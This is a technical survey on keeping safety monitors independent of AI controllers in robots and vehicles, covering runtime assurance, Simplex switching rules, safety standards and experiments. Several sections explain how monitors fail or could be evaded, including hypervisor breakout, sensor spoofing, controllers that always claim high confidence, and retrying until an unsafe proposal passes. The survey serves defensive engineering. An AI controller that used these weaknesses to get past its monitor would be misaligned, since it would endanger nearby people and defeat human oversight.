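Industrial robot arms usually go further, with safety processors that measure the arm's movement themselves. FANUC's Dual Check Safety function uses two processors to check the position and speed of the joints, and ABB's SafeMove runs on a safety controller separate from the robot's main computer. Sensors measure the joint angles, and the safety controller uses the arm's dimensions to calculate where the tool is. If the tool has moved 4 mm in 10 milliseconds, its speed is 400 mm/s, which exceeds the usual limit of 250 mm/s when a technician is guiding the arm with a hand-held control.

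Such a controller doesn't have to inspect commands, which avoids much of the difficulty M2MON would have in working out what a register write means for the robot's motion. The effect of a bad command shows up in the joint angles, whichever program sent it and by whatever route. The controller can then cut power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes hold the joints while the power is off. But the arm has already begun to move by the time the controller reacts, so the limits must allow for the stopping distance.

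Cutting the power at once can strain the machine or make it drop what it is carrying. In many robots, the main controller therefore brakes first, while the safety controller monitors the speed and cuts the power if the arm doesn't slow down as expected. This allows a gentle stop without relying on the main controller for safety.

A learned policy can run on such an arm without any change to the safety controller. The policy can still cause harm within the limits, for example by pouring the wrong chemical at a permitted speed. The method also doesn't suit a flying drone, which needs a fallback controller on the trusted side, in a design more similar to the pendulum's.

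### How separate is a safety island?

Chip makers now offer a compromise called a safety island, a small group of processor cores that sits inside a larger chip but has its own resources. Nvidia's Orin, which is used in both cars and robots, has one with its own memory, clock, supply voltage and CAN controllers. Texas Instruments' TDA4 chips for driver assistance contain a similar section. The island's cores usually work in lockstep, where two cores execute the same instructions and a circuit compares their results. This detects random hardware faults but not programming errors, which produce the same wrong result on both cores.

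A well-configured island protects against software failures on the main cores nearly as well as a second chip does. A program that runs from the island's own memory keeps running even if the AI controller crashes Linux or fills the main memory. An island is also a better place for a monitor than a virtual machine, because the monitor and the AI controller do not share a hypervisor or compete for the same cores.

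Shared start-up code and wiring can weaken the island's separation from the AI controller. The island often receives its program through the chip's common start-up sequence, which makes that start-up code part of the trusted computing base. The chip's internal wiring also connects the island to the AI controller's side. Hardware filters restrict which side may read, write or reset the other, but they protect the island only if an engineer has set them correctly and the AI controller's side can't change them.

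Physical faults are harder to contain because the safety island and the rest of the chip share one piece of silicon and one package. Overheating, a cracked solder joint or a manufacturing defect may disable both, so the brakes must respond safely when the whole chip stops sending signals. Even a chip with an island may have a second chip beside it. Nvidia's DRIVE AGX Orin development platform for cars, for example, also carries a separate safety microcontroller from Infineon.

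### A gateway between the AI and the car

In the driving example from *Governable AI*, the gateway is a second computer, and only it is wired to the car's sensors and actuators. It checks each command against its rules, then passes the command on, refuses it or replaces it with a safer one. One rule caps the steering angle at a maximum that depends on the car's speed.

The gateway also contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that keeps cryptographic records of the software a computer loads. At start-up, each piece of software checks the next before running it: first the loader, then the operating system, then the rule-checking program. The design can also require several people, such as a majority of a committee, to sign the rules. Changing even one byte of a signed file invalidates its signature.

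In the main test, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, planned routes across grids with blocked squares. The researchers used ten random maps of each size and ran each map ten times. None of the tests used a vehicle.

| Grid | Success without the rule checker | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When the model proposed a blocked square, the checker reported the violation and the model tried again until its next step was allowed. Retrying does no harm on a grid, but a car at 10 m/s travels 10 metres during each second of replanning, so it needs a fallback controller in the meantime.

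In other tests, Linux refused to load an altered rule-checking program or an altered rule file. In a bypass test, a malicious program could not open the channel to the actuators. But that program ran on the gateway's own Linux system, whereas the design puts the AI on a separate device. The test therefore checked a software permission, not the physical separation that the driving example depends on.

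### What the proof takes for granted

*Governable AI* claims provable safety against an AI with unlimited intelligence and the worst intentions. The claim rests on three assumptions: the AI and the machine it controls run on separate devices, the AI attacks only through software and networks, and people can write rules that are sufficient for safety. The third does most of the work. Let c be any command, s the state of the car, r the rules, and rectify(c, r, s) the command that the gateway sends after checking. The paper assumes that some set of rules exists for which

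rectify(c, r, s) ∈ Acceptable(s) for every c and s.

The theorem then concludes that the gateway will always send an acceptable command. Most of the proof shows that the loaded program and rules are the ones people signed. The proof gives no evidence that the rules are good, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

The assumption also covers every state of the car, including those where a collision is unavoidable. A car at 10 m/s that needs 10 metres to stop cannot avoid a person who steps out 6 metres ahead by braking. If there is no room to steer either, no command can prevent a collision, so none is acceptable. One could call full braking acceptable in that case, but then the theorem no longer guarantees that the car hits nobody. The state s must also be correct, because a gateway with a blinded camera may apply good rules to a road it wrongly registers as empty.

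The second gap is in the trusted platform. A signature establishes which program the gateway loaded, but that program may still have a flaw that an attacker can exploit while it runs. The paper treats an attack on the operating system as blocked because the TPM checks the system when it starts. The prototype runs Linux, which has millions of lines of code, and the paper suggests building the checker on general rule engines such as Drools. The threat model assumes an attacker who knows "every vulnerability", and such an attacker would look for one in this software. The proof assumes that the checker behaves as specified.

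The paper argues that even an AI with unlimited intelligence could break a signature only by trying all the keys, which would take longer than the Earth will exist. But nobody has proved that there is no faster way to factor large numbers, for instance. Mathematicians believe factoring is hard because they have looked for a fast method that works on ordinary computers and not found one, but an AI with unlimited intelligence might.

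In the model, silence from the AI counts as a command to do nothing, which the rules could convert into braking. But the program described in the implementation checks a command when one arrives, so it would also have to run on clock ticks to catch a frozen AI.

A gateway with sole control of the brakes still gives a stronger boundary than a software permission inside one computer. The safety argument would be more convincing if the gateway ran only a few thousand lines of code on a verified kernel, or used a chip with permanently fixed circuits.

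### What the safety standards ask for

Most safety standards require the designer to show that one part's failure cannot defeat another. They don't require a second chip, but separate hardware is often the easiest way to show this.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, requires designers to treat everything in a combined system as safety-related unless they demonstrate that the safety functions are sufficiently independent of the rest. Without that independence, the robot's neural network would have to meet the same development requirements as its monitor. Engineers have no practical way to meet those requirements for a large network, so they have a strong commercial reason to separate the two.

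In refineries and chemical plants, IEC 61511 distinguishes the ordinary control system from the safety system that shuts the plant down. The standard calls for enough separation that a failure of the control system doesn't compromise the safety system. A plant may count its ordinary control system as one layer of protection but claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for it. A similar limit would suit an AI controller that is reliable only most of the time.

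The road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, uses the term "freedom from interference" to mean that no failure can spread from one element to another and violate a safety requirement. For software, the standard considers interference through timing, memory and the exchange of information. The first two correspond to temporal and spatial isolation, and the third includes messages that arrive late, damaged or from the wrong sender.

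Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. The 2025 edition states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. It also includes the rules for robots that work beside people, which used to be a separate document. Under the earlier edition, safety functions generally had to keep working after any single fault, which is why so many robot safety controllers have two processors.

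For aircraft, ASTM F3269 comes closest to describing execution separation. It sets out a runtime assurance design in which a complex function, possibly a learned one, flies the aircraft until a monitor switches to a recovery function. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must be trustworthy enough for the hazard they control, while the complex function needs less assurance. The 2017 edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 revision extended the method to aircraft in general.

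### The EU Machinery Regulation

Parts of this will soon be law for most machines in the European Union. According to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the new Regulation applies to machinery placed on the market from 20 January 2027, and the older Machinery Directive applies before then.

Under its section on "protection against corruption", connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. Manufacturers must also protect against accidental and deliberate corruption and record evidence of interventions, whether lawful or not (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025, *Von der Schwachstelle zur Norm*). A supporting standard, EN 50742, concentrates on unauthorised interference from outside the machine, according to IBF Solutions. An AI controller that the manufacturer installed is not an outside source of interference, but damage it does to the monitor's memory might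 well count as accidental corruption.

Under another section, control systems whose behaviour evolves by itself must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. A monitor that the AI controller can't alter would be a natural way to meet both requirements.

Several older principles have also become legal requirements. The consolidated text on EUR-Lex requires stop controls to take priority over start controls and the emergency stop to work in every operating mode. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators. If the power or the network fails, protective devices must stay fully effective or give a stop command. These rules apply Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults to moving parts.

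CECIMO, the European association of machine tool makers, joined other industry groups in asking for the corruption rules to be delayed, in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026). According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the groups wanted the rules to start on 11 December 2027, together with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and estimated that compliance would cost more than a million euros for each machine platform. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed a delay, arguing that the dangers of remote access were not new. *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, a notice for an autumn 2026 webinar by the Swedish research institute RISE, still gives 20 January 2027 as the date for the Regulation.

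An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus changed the rules for AI on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines will now go into the Machinery Regulation instead of applying through the AI Act. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap this leaves and describes an imagined forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages.

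In that forklift, the learned component performs the safety function. The Regulation puts self-evolving safety components based on machine learning in a category with stricter conformity checks. A manufacturer may avoid this category by using AI only to propose movements and a fixed-rule monitor to ensure safety.

### Failures that reach both chips

Putting the monitor and the AI controller on separate chips prevents one from corrupting the other, but glare can still blind a camera that both use. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables two parts meant to protect against each other's failures. ISO 26262 distinguishes freedom from interference, which rules out failures that spread from one element to another, from independence, which also rules out failures with a common cause.

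The effect on risk can be large. Let A be a dangerous mistake by the AI controller and M a failure of the monitor to catch it. The probability of an accident is

P(A and M) = P(A) × P(M given A).

Suppose the AI controller steers towards a person once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one person in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, an accident happens about once in a million hours. Now suppose glare causes a fifth of the AI controller's mistakes and blinds the monitor every time. An accident then happens about once in 5,000 hours, although each component alone is as reliable as before.

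The designs above differ in what they leave shared.

| Design | What the monitor has to itself | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with an FPGA | Chip, memory and fallback controller | The pendulum's sensors |
| Robot safety controller | Processors and control of the motor power | Often the joint sensors |
| Safety island | Cores, memory and clock | Silicon, package and usually part of the start-up |
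| *Governable AI*'s gateway | Computer and connections to the actuators | Cameras, radar and GPS |

A shared design error can also make redundant units fail together. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one as a backup. Both ran the same software, which tried to store a number in a space too small for it. The backup shut down first and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second, so the rocket lost its guidance and broke up. A robot with two microcontrollers of the same model running the same program would be just as vulnerable to such an error.

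Buying the second chip from another supplier and having another team write its program helps, but less than you might expect. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People tend to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem, and an error in the specification affects every team.

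Because the monitor doesn't need to do the AI controller's job, it can use a different kind of sensor and make a simpler check. The AI controller may need cameras to tell a pallet from a person, while the monitor needs only a laser scanner to detect that something is in the way. Glare that disrupts the cameras may not affect the scanner. But dust may impair both sensors, and both may miss a glass door, so the designer has to consider such conditions one at a time.

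## How the monitor decides to intervene, and from what information

A monitor with its own chip and sensors can still fail if it overrules the AI controller at the wrong moment. It has to act while braking can still prevent a collision, but if it acts too early, the robot keeps stopping unnecessarily and its operators will want to turn the monitor off.

### From Simplex to runtime assurance

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in 1994, is the best-known framework for this decision. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* explains that it was originally designed to test new, complex controllers safely on safety-critical machines. Engineers later used it to update control software while the machine kept running. In both cases, nobody can be sure the new controller works until it has run on the real machine, and a bug could wreck the machine. Simplex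 therefore keeps a simpler, proven controller ready to take over.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) calls the three parts of a Simplex architecture the "advanced controller", the "baseline controller" and the "decision module". When the advanced controller is a neural network, these are the AI controller, the fallback controller and the monitor. Engineers certify only the baseline controller and the decision module. The decision module switches to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave its region of safe operation. Like an edit automaton, such a monitor can insert actions as well as block them.

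Runtime assurance is a broader term than Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety filter that receives the machine's state and a desired action, and outputs a safe action as close as possible to the desired one. Where a Simplex monitor would switch controllers, a safety filter might only lower a requested speed from 1.5 to 1.2 m/s.

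The primary controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system reacts to the aircraft's path towards the ground, so the reason the pilot had stopped flying did not matter.

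This independence from the primary controller makes the method attractive for neural networks. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback controller, which gets no harder as the network grows. But Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the safety of the primary controller.

### The recoverable set

By the time the machine breaks a limit, it is usually too late for the monitor to intervene. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so its current state is allowed, but no brakes can stop it in time.

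The monitor therefore needs a smaller set than the allowed states. This is the recoverable set, R, which contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from then on. R depends on both the machine and the fallback controller. Better brakes enlarge it, and a fallback controller that can steer around an obstacle may also enlarge it.

The monitor checks only at intervals, so it also has to consider what might happen before the next check. Let x be the current state, u the action that the AI controller proposes, s the time until the next check, and Reach(x, u, t) the set of all states the machine could be in after time t, given the possible disturbances. Phan and colleagues state a switching rule with two conditions, which for a single proposed action become:

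Reach(x, u, t) ⊆ Safe for every t ≤ s, and Reach(x, u, s) ⊆ R.

The left condition means that no accident can happen before the next check, and the right one means that the fallback controller will still be able to take over then. If both hold, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately, which works because the previous check ensured that the present state would be recoverable. The machine stays safe whatever the AI controller proposes, as long as it starts in R and the model behind Reach is correct.

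### The simplest case: stopping before a wall

Suppose that a robot is driving straight towards a wall and its fallback controller can only brake. Let v be the robot's speed, a its deceleration when braking, and T the total delay before the brakes take hold, including the wait for the next check. The robot travels vT during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so it needs a distance of

d = vT + v²/(2a).

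At 1.5 m/s, with braking at 2 m/s² and a total delay of 0.1 seconds, this is 0.15 + 0.5625 = 0.7125 metres. The monitor must therefore act by the time the wall is about 0.71 metres away. Other values change the distance considerably:

| Speed | Braking | Total delay | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 0.71 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.3 s | 1.01 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.1 s | 1.28 m |
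| 3 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.1 s | 2.55 m |

Doubling the speed more than triples the robot's stopping distance. The designer also has to assume the weakest braking the robot might ever have, perhaps with a full load on a wet floor, rather than the braking measured in a test on dry concrete.

The monitor must leave more room for people than for walls because people move. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.75 seconds to brake from 1.5 m/s, and it travels 0.71 metres in that time. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers another 1.28 metres, so the monitor must act when the person is still 1.99 metres away.

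The AI controller may also propose speeding up. If the robot accelerates at 1 m/s² during the 0.1-second delay, it travels 0.155 metres and reaches 1.6 m/s. It then needs another 0.64 metres to stop, for a total of almost 0.8 metres. When the robot is 0.75 metres from the wall, the monitor can therefore let it hold its speed but must block any acceleration. A monitor that doesn't examine the proposed action has to allow for the worst one and intervene at 0.8 metres every time.

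### The Pisa pendulum

For most machines, the recoverable set can't be calculated with a formula as simple as the one for stopping distance. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, by Federico Nesti and colleagues, uses a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a horizontal arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the rod balanced upright.

The neural network runs in a virtual machine with Linux and three processor cores. A second virtual machine, with one core and a small real-time operating system called Erika3, runs the monitor and the fallback controller and has sole access to the angle sensors and the motor.

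The state x consists of the angles of the rod and the arm, and how fast each is changing. The researchers could not calculate the recoverable set exactly, so they fitted the largest ellipsoid they could inside it. The monitor computes an "instability index".

I(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a 4 × 4 matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. When it reaches 1, the monitor switches to the fallback controller, which steers the pendulum back towards balance.

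The network gets control back only when the index falls below 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the deviation, the pendulum's deviation must first fall to about a third of what it was at the switch. With a single threshold for switching in both directions, the two controllers might alternate rapidly at the boundary.

Calculating the index took at most 0.38 microseconds, so most of the effort goes into finding P beforehand. To check the ellipsoid, the researchers simulated many states along its edge while varying the pendulum's physical parameters by 5%. They found no state from which the fallback controller failed, but note that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

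The monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and the control task every 4. In 10,000 samples, the longest round trip to the network, including its calculation, took 3.976 milliseconds, just 0.024 milliseconds less than the control period. Competition for the processor or memory could make a later reply miss the deadline, so the monitor also checks whether the network's latest command is fresh and can switch away from the network if it isn't.

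In the main demonstration, someone pushed the pendulum and the network's response drove it towards instability. The monitor switched control to the fallback controller, which restored the balance before the network resumed control. The researchers present this run as an illustration and give no success rate over many pushes. The network also had only 769 adjustable parameters, and they acknowledge that a pendulum doesn't need a neural network. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the switching mechanism, but little about how often a large AI controller would need it.

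### The prediction the pendulum's monitor left out

The pendulum's monitor tests only the pendulum's current state, although the switching rule requires testing where it could be at the next check. A bad command could therefore move the pendulum from just inside the ellipsoid to a state from which the fallback controller can't recover. The researchers acknowledge this, but they omitted the prediction because the system had little time and computing power to spare and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable set. They report that the problem never occurred in their experiments.

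Without a hidden margin, such an omission can cause a collision, as the robot approaching the wall shows. If its monitor ignored the 0.1-second delay, it would order braking at 0.5625 metres from the wall. The brakes would take hold at 0.4125 metres, and the robot would hit the wall at almost 0.8 m/s. In the pendulum, the gap between the ellipsoid and the true recoverable set apparently absorbs the error, but nobody has measured that gap exactly.

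A lower switching threshold could give the required protection without a prediction at run time. For instance, switching at 0.8 is enough if engineers can show that the index never rises by more than 0.2 between checks.

### The Pisa rover

The same researchers built a second system around a small rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. A neural network had to drive the rover along a corridor about 20 metres long, with one left turn and one right turn, until a camera detected a printed code at the end.

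The monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. It ignores points higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. These distances determine which of several zones the rover is in. In the outer zone the fallback controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, in the middle zone to 1 m/s, and in the inner zone it stops the rover until a person approves a restart. The researchers set the zone boundaries by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor, which made the braking distance hard to calculate.

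The front zones were tested by driving the rover at a wall at close to its maximum speed, and the rover stopped without hitting it. In another test, a cardboard box was thrown in front of the moving rover, and the monitor ordered a stop within one lidar period of 100 milliseconds. A rover at 3 m/s travels 30 centimetres in that time, so the zones must include that distance.

To simulate an attack, the researchers doubled the network's output, which raised the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover still completed the course without a collision or a safety stop. The zones slowed it in the turns and on a straight stretch where it began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast.

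In the attack, the researchers changed one number through a channel they had built for that purpose, and they concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. The test shows that the speed limits work on a network that drives too fast, but not whether an attacker who controlled the network's virtual machine could break through the hypervisor.

The side zones also have a weakness. The researchers kept them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They consider the small zones adequate because the network can't command more than 1 m/s. But that limit is part of the untrusted network, and the simulated attack removed it. The rover stayed safe in that run, but a monitor's margins should be based on limits that the monitor itself enforces.

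The rover's trusted side is also much larger than the pendulum's. It runs Ubuntu Linux, ROS 2, and ready-made drivers for the lidar and motors. The researchers removed internet access and unnecessary services, but a full Linux kernel remains in the trusted computing base, as in the VirtualDrone prototype. They report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is complex. Three of the seven authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor, so tests by an independent group would be valuable.

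### Which information the monitor can trust

Both Pisa monitors read their sensors directly, which matters because the switching rule is only as reliable as the state x it uses. On the rover, the lidar data goes first to the trusted side, which forwards the three distances to the network through a memory buffer that the network's side can read but not change, so a compromised network can't falsify the readings.

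The monitor doesn't use the rover's camera, which is on the network's side of the separation. The researchers argue that lidar measures distance directly, while distance estimates from camera images have larger errors and depend more on lighting. Interpreting images also usually takes learned software, which would then become part of the monitor.

A monitor can use the AI controller's reports to shorten its list of permitted actions without doing harm, according to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026). For example, when the controller reports a person, the monitor can slow the robot even if the scanner shows nothing. The paper contrasts this with a rule that skips a check whenever the controller reports high confidence, which lets the controller bypass the monitor by always reporting high confidence.

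Direct access to a sensor doesn't stop someone from feeding it false signals from outside. The Pisa researchers recorded no missed obstacles, and they think a miss would usually indicate spoofing or a malfunction. They recommend a separate check for sensor faults but did not build one. The rover's network and monitor use the same lidar distances, so a false reading would affect both.

A second sensor of a different kind helps if the monitor uses the more cautious of the two readings. For example, if a laser scanner measures four metres of free space through a glass door but an ultrasonic sensor detects the glass at one metre, the monitor should act on the one-metre reading. However, a fault in either sensor, or an attack on it, can then stop the robot, which is acceptable in a warehouse but perhaps not on a motorway.

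### Deciding with an incomplete view

Even honest sensors don't show everything. A shelf may hide the next aisle, and a scanner near the floor can't see a load hanging from above. The monitor then has several possible states to consider instead of one. If C is the set of states that its measurements can't rule out, and A(x) is the set of actions that are safe in state x, Wan and colleagues let the monitor approve only actions in

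⋂ A(x) over all x in C,

that is, actions that are safe in every state that might be the true one.

Suppose the robot is approaching a corner and can see only 0.3 metres of floor ahead. An obstacle might stand just beyond that point, so the robot must be able to stop within 0.3 metres. With braking at 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the stopping-distance formula gives a maximum speed of about 0.91 m/s. The maximum is lower if the hidden obstacle might be a walking person. Better measurements shrink C, the set of possible states, which lets the robot drive faster. As long as C contains the true state, poor measurements make the robot slower but not less safe.

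Wan and colleagues also prove a limit on what a monitor can achieve when two situations look alike. Suppose that driving on is safe in an open corridor but not when a glass door closes it. Let α be the probability that the monitor approves something unsafe when the door is closed, and β the probability that it refuses to let the robot drive on when the corridor is open. Let δ measure how different the sensor readings are in the two situations, from 0 for identical to 1 for readings that never overlap. Then

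α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the scanner barely detects glass, δ might be 0.1. Keeping α at or below 0.01 then requires a β of at least 0.89, so the robot would refuse to drive through an open corridor at least 89% of the time. Processing the same readings differently cannot avoid this. The designer can instead add a sensor that detects glass, keep the robot out of areas with glass doors, or make it approach slowly enough to stop in either case.

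### When a safety case can rest on the monitor alone

A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Developers may retrain an AI controller every few weeks, so they would like a safety case that covers only the monitor and the fallback controller and stays valid after each retraining. In a draft theory paper, Wan and colleagues work out when this is possible.

Their result needs complete mediation and a fallback controller that engineers have certified separately. It also places a strict requirement on the monitor. At each step, the entire set of actions that the monitor would approve must be free of unsafe ones, and not only the action that the AI controller happens to propose. Under these conditions, the probability of a safety violation during a run is at most

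Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η.

Here Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside C, the monitor's set of possible states. ε_t is the probability that the monitor incorrectly computes, at step t, which actions are safe for every state in C. η is the remaining risk from the fallback controller and the engineers' analysis of the machine.

This bound doesn't depend on the AI controller. The proof covers even a controller that uses the true state and the monitor's approved set to pick the worst approved action. Replacing such a controller mid-run doesn't change the bound either.

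With 10,000 checks in a run and an error probability of 0.0001 at each, the terms ε_t add up to 1, and the bound becomes worthless. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend that the approval step be a fixed calculation without any statistical test, such as the stopping-distance formula. Every ε_t is then zero, and all the uncertainty about the world is in Γ. In the classic Simplex architecture, where the monitor knows the state exactly, only η remains.

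Γ also needs care. Suppose 13 numbers describe a robot's state and the monitor has a 95% confidence interval for each. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 13 intervals contain the true values is only 0.95¹³, or about 51%.

### Why testing one proposal at a time can fail

Wan and colleagues criticise a common way of certifying monitors, in which engineers test how often the monitor wrongly approves a single unsafe action and present that rate as the system's error rate. Many AI controllers propose another action after a rejection, or generate several candidates at once. If every candidate is unsafe, the monitor wrongly approves each with probability α, and these errors are independent, then the probability that at least one of k candidates gets through is

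1 − (1 − α)^k.

If the monitor wrongly approves 5% of unsafe candidates and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40% for 10 candidates and 92% for 50. Ordinary retrying creates this risk even if the AI controller isn't hostile. Real errors may not be independent. If the monitor makes exactly the same mistake on every candidate, retrying adds no risk. In the worst case, the chance equals the error rate multiplied by the number of candidates, up to 100%.

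A stopping-distance monitor uses its measurements to set the highest permitted speed before the AI controller proposes anything. Repeating a request for an excessive speed therefore doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

Wan and colleagues report no experiments and don't explain how to calculate which actions are safe in a given state, which is the hard part for most machines. Their requirement is exact only about whether the monitor can approve unsafe actions. A monitor that fails to meet it might still never cause an accident, because an action that hasn't been proven safe can turn out to be harmless.

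The result also covers only a single monitor on a single path to the actuators. Phan and colleagues show how monitors can depend on one another. Their rover must never run out of power, so its mission planner has a fallback controller that returns to the last charging station when the battery runs low. The planner's monitor relies on the return trip using no more energy than the rover has used since leaving the station. The navigation component's fallback controller guarantees this, but its advanced controller does not, because it might take a detour. When the planner switches to its fallback controller, navigation must therefore switch to its own, even if the navigation monitor has detected no problem.

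### Small monitors and hazards of meaning

The pendulum's index, the rover's zones and the stopping-distance rule are short calculations that engineers can analyse thoroughly. But they deal with positions and speeds, and some hazards depend on what an object is. For example, a limit on speed or distance can't distinguish a robot arm putting a metal bowl in a microwave oven from one putting in a glass bowl, because both arms move at the same speed and reach into the same space.

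A learned monitor that sees the camera image and the written instruction could in principle recognise the metal bowl. But Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor was that it can be analysed completely, and engineers can't do that with a large network. They also can't list the images on which it will fail. The monitors that engineers can verify miss hazards that depend on what an object is or what an instruction means, so the main disagreement about how to build monitors is whether to use one that might catch these hazards but is as hard to verify as the AI controller.

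*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned monitor for robot arms that run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The monitor scores each sequence of five movements before the arm carries it out. The researchers collected about 1.28 million sequences from simulated practice and used 92% of them for training. Another network estimated how much each sequence helped or harmed the task, and the researchers subtracted a penalty from the estimate if the sequence came shortly before a failure such as a collision or a dropped object.

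On separate test data, the monitor passed 2.0% of the invalid sequences and rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. In simulated tasks, with 10,000 attempts in each of four groups, it raised the average success rate from 30.79% to 37.62%. Choosing at random among several candidates brought no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the monitor's scores rather than from generating more candidates.

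These results are useful for a quality filter but are weaker evidence of safety, because "valid" here means roughly "likely to help the task succeed", and a harmful task can succeed too. Only about 5% of sequences in the full dataset were invalid. At that rate, the monitor would correctly reject about 49 of every 1,000 sequences and wrongly reject about 47, so almost half of its interventions would be unnecessary.

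When the monitor rejects a candidate, the model generates another, up to a limit of five. If the monitor's errors were independent, its 2% chance of accepting an invalid candidate would grow to an almost 10% chance of accepting at least one of five. Even if the monitor correctly rejects all five, the arm carries out the one with the highest score, so when every candidate is unsafe, an unsafe one always reaches the motors. A certified fallback controller would be a better last resort. The monitor also skips the first 20 steps of each task.

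Each check took 183.9 milliseconds on average. If the robot approaching the wall braked that much later, its stopping distance would grow from 0.71 to 0.99 metres. This delay may be acceptable on a slow arm.

### Checking a learned safety function while it runs

Another approach is to learn a mathematical safety argument, called a barrier certificate, and then watch for signs that it is wrong. The certificate is a function B that assigns a danger score to every state. The score must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average as the machine moves. If these conditions hold, a machine starting in state x₀ stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀), so a starting score of 0.05 gives a probability of at least 95%.

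When engineers learn B from data, the score may rise in situations that the data didn't include. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, designed a monitor that tests for this during operation. It works like a gambler who starts with one coin and repeatedly bets that the score will rise:

M_next = M × (1 + λ × (B_next − B)).

M is the gambler's money and λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor sets before each step. With λ = 5, a rise of 0.02 in the score multiplies the money by 1.1, and a fall of 0.02 multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate is valid, the gambler makes no money on average, and the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm when M reaches 1/α, with at most a probability α of a false alarm.

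The researchers tested it on an arm under a pre-trained vision-language-action model. They defined the safe set as a box around the workspace and introduced six faults, such as rotating the commanded direction by 180 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. They ran each fault on three tasks, with ten starting positions per task, for a total of 180 faulty runs. The arm left the box in 83 of these runs without an automatic stop, and in 19 when the alarm triggered a protective stop. No run without a fault raised an alarm, and the calculation took less than half a millisecond per step.

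In several runs, the arm left the box within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence to stop it. This happened even though the researchers had lowered the alarm threshold for the early part of each run, which raises the guaranteed upper limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, the arm left the box in 40 runs despite the stop. The stop also didn't help complete the tasks, since the arm finished 12 of the 180 without it and 10 with it.

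Cao and colleagues stress that their monitor looks for evidence against the certificate and does not predict when the machine will enter an unsafe state. In another test, they altered the behaviour of a mathematical model, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although none became unsafe. A machine can also move towards an unsafe state without triggering an alarm, as long as the score behaves as the certificate allows.

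A simpler monitor would probably have done better for the box. If it can measure the hand's position and speed, it can apply the stopping-distance rule at each wall without waiting for statistical evidence. A learned certificate is more useful for machines whose recoverable set nobody can work out by hand.

### Combining the two

A robot can have both kinds of monitor if the learned one may only remove actions from the set that the simple one permits:

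permitted = permitted_simple ∩ permitted_learned.

If the learned monitor fails to detect the metal bowl, the arm still stays within its speed and distance limits. If it detects a metal bowl that isn't there, the arm won't perform a harmless task. In both cases, the learned monitor cannot approve a movement that the simple monitor has ruled out. This meets the condition that Wan and colleagues set for information from an untrusted source. On a drone, the fallback controller must also be ready to take over when the learned monitor repeatedly rejects proposals.

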